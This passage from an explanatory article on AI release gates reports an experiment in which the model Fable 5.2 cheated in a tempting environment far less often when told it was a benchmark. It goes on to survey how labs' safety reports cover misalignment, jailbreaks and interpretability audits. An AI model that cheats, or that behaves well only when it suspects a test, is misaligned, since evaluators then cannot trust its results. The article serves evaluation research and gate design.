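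In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). A release gate that allowed cheating in up to 10% of runs would have passed Fable 5.2 only when the prompt included the sentence.

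The work took a couple of days, Peralice calls it very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment. But the method is simple to describe and would suit a release gate. The added sentence is a perturbation that shouldn't change what the model does, so a team can run its tests with and without it and set a limit on the difference. The tests for the two checks in this report are especially easy for a model to recognize as tests, because real users rarely send the same question 20 times with different typos.

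### What frontier laboratories test before release

The companies that build the most capable models mainly ask whether a model could help cause severe harm and whether their safeguards would prevent it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research carried out by AI, and harmful manipulation. The report still placed misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, under an "exploratory approach". By October 2026, Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon had a long chapter on loss of control, including an assessment of cheating and overreach.

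In several of these areas, Google assesses the model against a "critical capability level", the point at which its abilities would become dangerous without extra safeguards. Google can still release a model that crosses this level. Anthropic took a similar approach in 2025, using tests to help decide both whether and how to release Claude Opus 4. In the model's system card, Anthropic explained that the tests had informed its decision to release the model under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than the Level 2 it chose for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

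Neither explanation stability nor OOD detection is one of Google's four areas or a heading in the Gemini 4 Argon report's chapters on misuse and safeguards. Neither is named in the categories of xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which sorts its pre-release safety tests into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, has headings that include biological threats, cybersecurity, safeguards and the safety of agents.

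Some of the tests resemble OOD detection. Google measures how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around them and are often very unusual. xAI filters inputs to Grok 4 Fast for abuse. But such a filter is meant to block harmful requests, whether or not they are familiar, so it should block a common request for bomb instructions and accept a harmless question in a rare language.

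One likely reason for the gap is that a laboratory releases one model for thousands of products and can't write down an intended range for all of them. The lender can write one down for its own assistant, and could add both checks to a gate like the marketing assistant's five-part gate.

However, explanations do play a part in Anthropic's assessment. For the audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. According to cheema, a score of 5 means the evidence is weak or unconnected to anything the model did, while 6 means the readings connect it to a choice. The 43% counts transcripts that scored 6 or more, so small changes in the readings could shift it. Anthropic could test this by rewording the transcripts slightly, repeating the review and counting how many scores cross that threshold in either direction.
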